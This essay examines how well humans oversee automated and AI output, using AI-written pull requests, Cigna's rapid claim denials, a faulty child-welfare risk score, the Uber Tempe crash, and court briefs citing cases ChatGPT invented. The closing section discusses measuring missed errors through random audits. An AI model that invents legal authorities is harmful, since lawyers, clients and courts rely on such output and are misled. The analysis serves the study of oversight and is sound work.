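In projects with both AI-written and human-written code, people were about as likely to review one as the other, but about 26% of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human-written code. A programmer who gives such an instruction may have read the code closely or only seen that a test failed.

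The developer who asked an agent for code may have checked it before merging, even if the pull request has no recorded review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

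Agarwal and colleagues also followed the same projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14% that was normal for human code. If people were simply growing used to AI code, one would expect the share to rise. Yet Yu and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects began to require a review while each reviewer put less effort into it.

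Other records suggest that people do challenge AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that code from four of the five agents it compared drew more comments than human code, although people merged all five agents' code faster. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues note that people have merged AI-written pull requests less often than human ones.

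These reviewers seem quite different from the users who approved 97% of commands. A pull request stays on the screen, often comes with an explanation, and becomes part of a program that the reviewer may have to maintain. But reviewers may comment more because they read more closely or because the code is worse, and a pull request may be merged quickly because the reviewer was careless or because the change was simple. None of these figures is a miss rate, because nobody planted known faults in the pull requests or later counted what the reviewers had overlooked.

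### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Records of how long reviewers spent on an item can settle whether anyone read it, which approval rates can't do. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal documents from the US health insurer Cigna, whose software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. The software used a list of rules rather than a modern AI model, but the doctor was in the same position as someone approving an AI's decision.

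Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials in ten seconds. If properly reviewing a patient's file takes at least a minute, the doctors could have done so for at most 2% of the claims.

Former employees said that the doctors never saw the patient records, so medical ability had little effect on the reviews. The company had built the system to avoid spending time on review, so lack of time doesn't describe the cause well either. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases, and estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

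Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. The company declined to give further details. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members later sued over the system.

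The records don't show how many denials were wrong. A correct list of rules would produce correct denials whether or not a doctor read the file, and the 5% of patients who might appeal is not an estimate of the error rate. One patient who did appeal had been denied $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the medical record and found the test necessary. A reviewer may have had to open the file to catch this error, but opening it was not enough for the second Cigna doctor to catch it.

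### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

People did much better in a study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report if a child in the case had a high predicted risk of removal from home.

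A software fault sometimes made the tool read data as zero and display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Among the investigated families, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

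Staff did take the tool into account. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71% of the families that the correct score placed in the highest risk group, up from 58%. They seem to have combined the score with what they learned from the call and the county's files.

They were less successful when the tool wrongly labelled an investigation as mandatory. They still investigated 57% of those reports, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the label, but some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons not reflected in the score. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones.

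The study can't show that any worker recognised a score as faulty, because workers who gave more weight to an alarming phone call than to a middling score would produce the same pattern. A correct decision serves the child equally well whether or not the worker noticed the error.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the results depended on staff having access to the calls and to the original records, which still held the data missing from the score. Staff also had time to look at them, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. They could not vary any of these conditions, so their explanation is a plausible guess. But the hotline and the insurer both gave trained staff a computer's recommendation, and the obvious difference is that looking at the evidence was a normal part of the hotline's work.

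### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains unusually detailed evidence about what the operator could see and where she looked.

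The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it withheld emergency braking and left the operator to intervene. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

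The operator failed at one of the four steps in catching an error, the one that corresponds to reading the item. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. Phone records show a television programme was streaming throughout the drive. She told investigators she had been using the company's tablet, but its log recorded no activity just before the crash.

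Streetlights lit the road, nothing blocked the driver's view, and investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She would probably have recognised the danger, since her training had included pedestrians who cross unexpectedly. She could also have braked or steered, but she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact.

The board ruled out fatigue and inexperience as factors. The driver was almost two and a half hours into her shift but had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and she had completed the same route 73 times. The board described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and said research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures. That finding doesn't explain this drive very well, though it may be true of long watches in general. The programme began streaming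 about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not gradually fade during the trip. It seems more likely that she had learned from dozens of uneventful laps that she could look away.

Uber's policy banned phone use and allowed dismissal for a violation. But managers rarely checked the recordings from inside the cars, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had used phones and dismissed nine of them. Nobody had checked this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a reward for good performance a few months earlier. A severe penalty gives people little reason to pay attention if they don't expect to be caught.

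About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars. After the crash, it restored the second operator, limited driving to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that send an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds. These changes address attention rather than skill. Because Uber introduced them together, no one could tell from later safety records how much each one helped.

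### Court filings that cite invented cases

In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Similar filings have continued to reach courts around the world, and the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about them. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

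Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know that an AI can invent a case or where to look one up. But more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, runs a free website that shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Checking takes little skill and, for a brief with a few citations, little time.

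The next table compares these filings with the Uber crash.

| Step | Uber test car | Invented case in a lawyer's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the item | the operator was looking down | the lawyer may have read the whole brief |
| Having the evidence | clear view of a lit road | a free search away, but the lawyer did not look or ignored the result |
| Recognising the error | probable for an attentive driver | easy once a search finds no such case |
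| Acting on it | brakes and steering within reach | delete the citation |

A lawyer can read every word of a brief and still miss an invented case, because its name and number look like those of a real one. The lawyer can find the error only by searching for the case. Nearly all lawyers who skip that search are probably able to do it, but they may trust the AI, be in a hurry or have handed the job to a colleague. Judges often don't give the reason in their decisions.

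Penalties have not prevented these failures. In the spring of 2026, Charlotin's entries included many fines of between $1,000 and $2,500, as well as heavier sanctions. Alabama's Supreme Court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200 and referred the matter to the bar. Fines at the lower end may be too small to change behaviour. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs 20 minutes to look up 20 citations. The check costs $100, so avoiding a $2,500 fine justifies it only if the chance of a fine is above 4%. Damage to a lawyer's reputation can cost far more than the check, but it deters only lawyers who think about it before filing.

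Judges and arbitrators, whose job is to test lawyers' arguments, also miss some invented cases. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court set aside a lower court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of the AI material. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

### Failures that nobody records

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI tools, which would mean that lawyers have fewer errors to catch, not that they catch more of them. The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because the counts for recent quarters could rise as he adds cases later. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total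 at 712. The current total and the quarterly figures imply about 944 cases from before 2026, so he seems to have added more than 200 of them since.

Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) likewise describes the known incidents as a very small share of US litigation, but notes that courts may fail to detect others. Lawyers' miss rate can't be calculated from the database, because nobody knows how many invented cases they removed before filing. For example, if 800 invented cases remained in filings, lawyers could have caught 99% of an original 80,000 or half of an original 1,600.

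The database is also skewed towards the errors that are easiest to prove. Hicks lists others that a search for the citation won't reveal, such as a real case that doesn't support the argument, a decision that a higher court has overturned, or a concession that harms the client. Finding these takes careful reading, and sometimes a lawyer who knows both the law and the client. Reviewers' ability is more likely to be a limit with these errors than with invented cases, but they look like ordinary legal writing and seldom lead to a published decision. As AI tools stop inventing cases, the number of recorded failures could fall while the errors that are harder to find go unnoticed.

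Accident reports have the same gap. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Nobody was crossing then, and without the later death nobody would have examined the recording. To learn how often lapses like this occur, Uber would have had to review a random sample of ordinary drives. Courts could likewise check every citation in a random sample of filings, and a software company could plant harmless test commands at random among its users' real requests.
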